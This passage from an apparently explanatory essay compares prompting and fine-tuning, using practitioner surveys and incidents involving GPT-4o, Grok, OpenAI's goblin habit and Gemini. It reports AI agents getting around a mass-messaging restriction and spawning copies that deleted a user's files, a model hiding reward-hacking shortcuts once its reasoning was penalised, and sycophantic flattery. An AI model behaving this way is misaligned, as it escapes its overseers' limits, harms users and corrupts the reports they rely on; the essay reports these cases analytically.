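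| Technique | Share of technique labels |
|---|---|
| Giving the model a role | over 45% |
| Structured output | 12.9% |
| Steps of the task spelled out in the prompt | 10.3% |
| Marked sections | 7.8% |
| Examples of the output | 3.3% |
| Asking the model to split the task itself | 0.6% |

These are shares of all labels, and a prompt with three techniques has three labels, so the table doesn't show what percentage of prompts contain examples. The label for examples also covers only those that show how to organise the output. Decomposition, at 10.9% for both kinds together, here refers only to steps listed inside one prompt. If a developer splits a task over three calls, they appear as three unrelated entries, so the collection can't show how common such chains are.

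Popularity is also weak evidence that a technique works. Roles are by far the most common technique in the table, although Basmov and colleagues cite reports that they do little for recent models. The collection covers only Python files that use one of two common programming interfaces, and it excludes companies' private code. It does not show how well the prompts worked or whether anyone had fine-tuned the models they were used with.

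### How many teams train weights

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about agents, meaning programs in which a model carries out several steps and uses tools. They collected the data between April and November 2025 and analysed 86 survey responses about systems in use or in pilot tests.

Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models without any supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of their own. Five used supervised fine-tuning. Three of those five did so only for certain large clients, and four also ran untuned models. One team, in scientific research, used a model trained with reinforcement learning.

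The abstract lists the first figure, 70%, alongside percentages from the survey, but it comes only from the interviews. Even with a random sample, 14 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share from about 48% to 85%. This sample wasn't random, since the researchers started from their own professional contacts, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

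Most teams also wrote their prompts by hand, often with help from a language model. In the survey, 34% wrote them without such help, 45% wrote them with it, and 9% used a prompt optimiser. One of the researchers, Agrawal, is first author on the paper introducing the prompt optimiser GEPA, so the team had no reason to want a low figure for optimisers. About half of the systems had prompts of under 500 tokens, while a few exceeded 10,000. The interviews suggest that very long prompts are typical of agents that serve outside customers and need many safeguards.

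Sixteen of the 20 teams defined the sequence of tasks in advance, sometimes with more than 20 subtasks. One agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task but can't change the order.

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) later found a similar preference among people who build coding agents. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, they interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations and surveyed 80 more. Teams commonly started by prompting an existing model, the cheapest option, and turned to low-rank adapters, fine-tuning or further pretraining only if prompting fell short. The study doesn't give a share comparable to the 70%. Its sample also leans towards large technology companies, and five interviewees trained code models for a living.

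### A company that gave up on the single prompt

*A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (Dhingra, Menon and Antony, 2026) describes a change from one prompt to several phases. An Australian wholesale distributor was moving more than 250 connections between its computer systems to a new platform, and each connection needed a long design document with fifteen prescribed sections.

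At first the team asked GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to write the whole document from one comprehensive prompt. The results were plausible but generic, skipped some sections without saying so and relied on unstated assumptions. The team then divided the work:

1. The first phase gives the model the functional description, the company's standards, the template and pairs of earlier descriptions and finished documents. The model drafts about three quarters of the document and leaves marked gaps for the rest.
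2. A person checks the draft.
3. The second phase adds diagrams and detailed tables for logging and errors, followed by another check.

Without any fine-tuning, writing time for fifteen documents fell from 793 to 300 hours, or from about 53 to 20 hours each. Reviewers rated the documents 74.3% accurate on average. The benefit was smallest for the most complex connections, where accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 91% for the simplest.

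These savings are relative to people writing the documents by hand, and four of the fifteen baselines are experts' estimates instead of recorded hours. Dhingra and colleagues did not measure the single prompt on the same documents. The new process also added example documents, more background material and human checks, and these may have contributed as much to the improvement as the phases did. The researchers work for an IT company and did the study as part of its commercial work, so they have some reason to present the method favourably.

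The design does avoid two weaknesses that the decomposition experiments revealed. The model works from the source documents instead of a summary alone, and a person can catch an error before the next phase builds on it.

### Reasons for prompting and for training

Developers who prefer prompts mostly give practical reasons. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed wanted methods they could read, control and revise quickly. Fine-tuning took considerable work, and they had to repeat it whenever they moved to a new version of the underlying model. Two teams said existing models already met their needs. Only a quarter of the teams tested their systems against a fixed set of tasks with expected answers, so their choice is weak evidence that prompting scores at least as well as training.

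How well a prompt works also depends on the model version. Some teams kept an old model running beside its replacement because they had developed their prompts and tests around the old one's behaviour. Practitioners told Lyu and colleagues that a provider's update could change an agent's planning and tool use even though the team had changed nothing. Rules that had compensated for a weaker model sometimes held back a stronger one. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to review their instruction files and task prompts to avoid bloated context. Rewriting a prompt is still usually much cheaper than retraining, so updates cost less for teams that rely on prompts.

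Cost per call can favour either method. For most of the interviewed teams, the price of running a leading model was negligible next to the salaries of the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. The cost of a long prompt matters more in a high-volume service. One team fine-tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance on processors that the company already owned. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time trained weights. That is too few teams to establish a pattern, but a smaller trained model is an obvious way to get faster answers.

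Andrew Ng, who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimates in *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To* that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees using fine-tuning could get good results with simpler techniques. The figure is his impression from companies he knows, not a count. For the remaining teams, he knows of no better way to reach their goal. His example is a support chatbot that makes the right software call 95% of the time from a prompt but needs to reach 99%. He also recommends fine-tuning for a personal writing style, which is hard to put into rules, and for bringing a small model up to the level of a large one on a narrow task.

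Microsoft sells fine-tuning, and it makes a stronger case for it. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) argues that businesses need consistent, policy-compliant output and that prompts "do not change model behavior". Prompts do change a model's output, often greatly, so the claim holds only in the sense that the weights stay the same. The article reports the following results:

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
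|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70–80% | 88–95% |
| Prompt length | 800–1,200 tokens | 200–400 tokens |
| Cost of running | 1.0 | 0.5–0.7 |

The figures point in the same direction as the experiments on context distillation. But Microsoft doesn't explain how it obtained the figures or which tasks they cover. The table also leaves out the cost of training and doesn't show how the original model would have done with a better prompt.

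### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to correct the behaviour of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after an update made it excessively agreeable. The model praised poor ideas, endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* the following month. The update had combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The model had done well in automatic evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

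OpenAI completed the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Changing the prompt was faster even though OpenAI already had the older weights. Training a corrected model would have taken longer still.

The two remedies came so close together that it's impossible to tell from this episode how well the new prompt would have worked by itself. OpenAI evidently didn't consider the new prompt enough. The fault arose in training, so the case illustrates a risk of changing the weights as well as the speed of changing a prompt.

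### Prompt changes in Grok

Developers can correct a prompt within hours, but a harmful change can take effect just as quickly. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. According to xAI, somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, require a review of every change and monitor the bot around the clock.

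In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI traced this to a software update, active for 16 hours, that added outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. These told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, human way. The company said these instructions led the bot to echo extremist posts from the same conversation.

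This explanation is consistent with experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which harmful text in a prompt had little effect until the prompt also included an instruction to imitate it. Here, the thread contained the harmful text, and the instruction about tone served as the instruction to imitate it.

If xAI's account is correct, the same weights produced acceptable output before the update and bad output while it was in effect, which is closer to a controlled comparison than most incidents provide. However, xAI had a reason to blame the prompt, because a faulty instruction can be deleted quickly, while a fault in the weights would raise doubts about the whole model. The prompt may also have been only part of the cause, since another model given the same instructions might not have echoed such posts.

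### Goblins

OpenAI's models also picked up a much less harmful habit, which the company later suppressed with a line in a prompt. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors. By GPT-5.4, the habit was strongest in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Those responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy setting as without it.

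The system prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language and didn't mention goblins. The model's mentions of them came from a reward that OpenAI had used in reinforcement learning to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem.

This reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit of mentioning creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words more likely in general. In the inoculation experiments, directly instructing the model to show a trait, but only during training, often kept the trait from spreading. The Nerdy prompt was an instruction to be playful, not to mention creatures,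 so mentions of creatures probably remained unexpected enough that training changed the weights to make them more likely.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees noticed the habit when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

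The prompt was useful because OpenAI could add a line to a finished model's prompt without waiting for the next model. But the habit stayed in the weights, and OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins with and without the line. It did publish a command that starts Codex with the line deleted, for users who want the creature references back.

### Rules that users can remove

Codex users can delete the line because their computers store a copy of the instructions. With an ordinary chat service, the company's server adds the system prompt φ to every request, so users can contradict φ in their messages but can't remove it.

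This protection disappears when a company releases a model's weights. Anyone who downloads θ can run it with their own software and choose the whole input text, including an empty system prompt. θ contains no check that the developer's φ is present. Constrained decoding and output filters are separate software, so the user can leave them out too. Of the methods discussed so far, only training leaves a restriction in the weights that the user downloads.

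Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to limit misuse of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its failure rate doubled, but it remained far more capable than the previous model, which had scored 33%. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning about how software works, so a model good at both can probably work out a great deal that its training data omitted.

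Restrictions in the weights aren't permanent, since a user who has the weights and suitable data could try to teach the model the missing material. That takes more skill and money than deleting a system prompt, so the restriction may stop casual misuse even if it can't stop a determined group.

Some users remove a prompt's rules by accident. One practitioner told Lyu and colleagues about an agent that started several thousand copies of itself. The copies filled their context windows, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. In another case, an agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it got around a restriction on mass messaging. Both stories are second-hand and lack technical detail. The researchers recommend enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt, for example by restricting the agent's access rights or requiring human approval, and 80.8% of the survey's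 respondents rated this effective.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Training can also suppress the signs of a problem without fixing it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, which are ways of completing a task without doing it as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

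Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, since a penalty can teach the model to leave out the evidence. The shop could make the same mistake if it asked for an explanation with each record and gave low scores to explanations that mentioned the customer's demands. The model might then stop mentioning the demands but still mark the emails as urgent.

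This was one accidental run, so it is no guide to how often training goes wrong like this.

### What OpenAI wants in the weights

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, divides control between training and prompts. According to Newsroom America's summary of the 29 October 2026 version, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

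The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec differ in how easily a prompt can change them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that root-level rules can come only from the Spec, that users can explicitly override user-level principles, and that guidelines are weak defaults that context alone may override. The update leaves the order of authority essentially unchanged. One rule that moved from root level to user level covers controlling and reporting the side effects of the model's actions.

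The new version also removes most of the detailed rules on style and organises the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the changes by saying that as models take more consequential actions, they will meet situations their instructions don't address, and will need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement. OpenAI is therefore exploring ways to train models on why its principles matter, as well as what they require.

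Research on emergent misalignment gives some indirect support to the idea that teaching models reasons makes them follow the Spec more reliably. In that research, the apparent reason for writing insecure code affected what a model learned from it. But OpenAI has not yet shown that teaching reasons has this effect. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

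A model that looks beyond the literal instruction would help the shop in some cases and could harm it in others. If a customer wrote that a kettle smelled of burning, the model should recognise the danger, though no example covered it. But the shop's database needs exactly four categories, so the model shouldn't add a fifth, even if it concludes that doing so would serve the customer better. The Spec tries to prevent the model from substituting its own judgement in this way. The model may point out something that a person would want to consider, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as a decision they have made.

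Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Spec because several principles point to the same answer in each, so they don't explain difficult cases. The examples in the shop's prompt would have the same weakness if none showed a borderline case.
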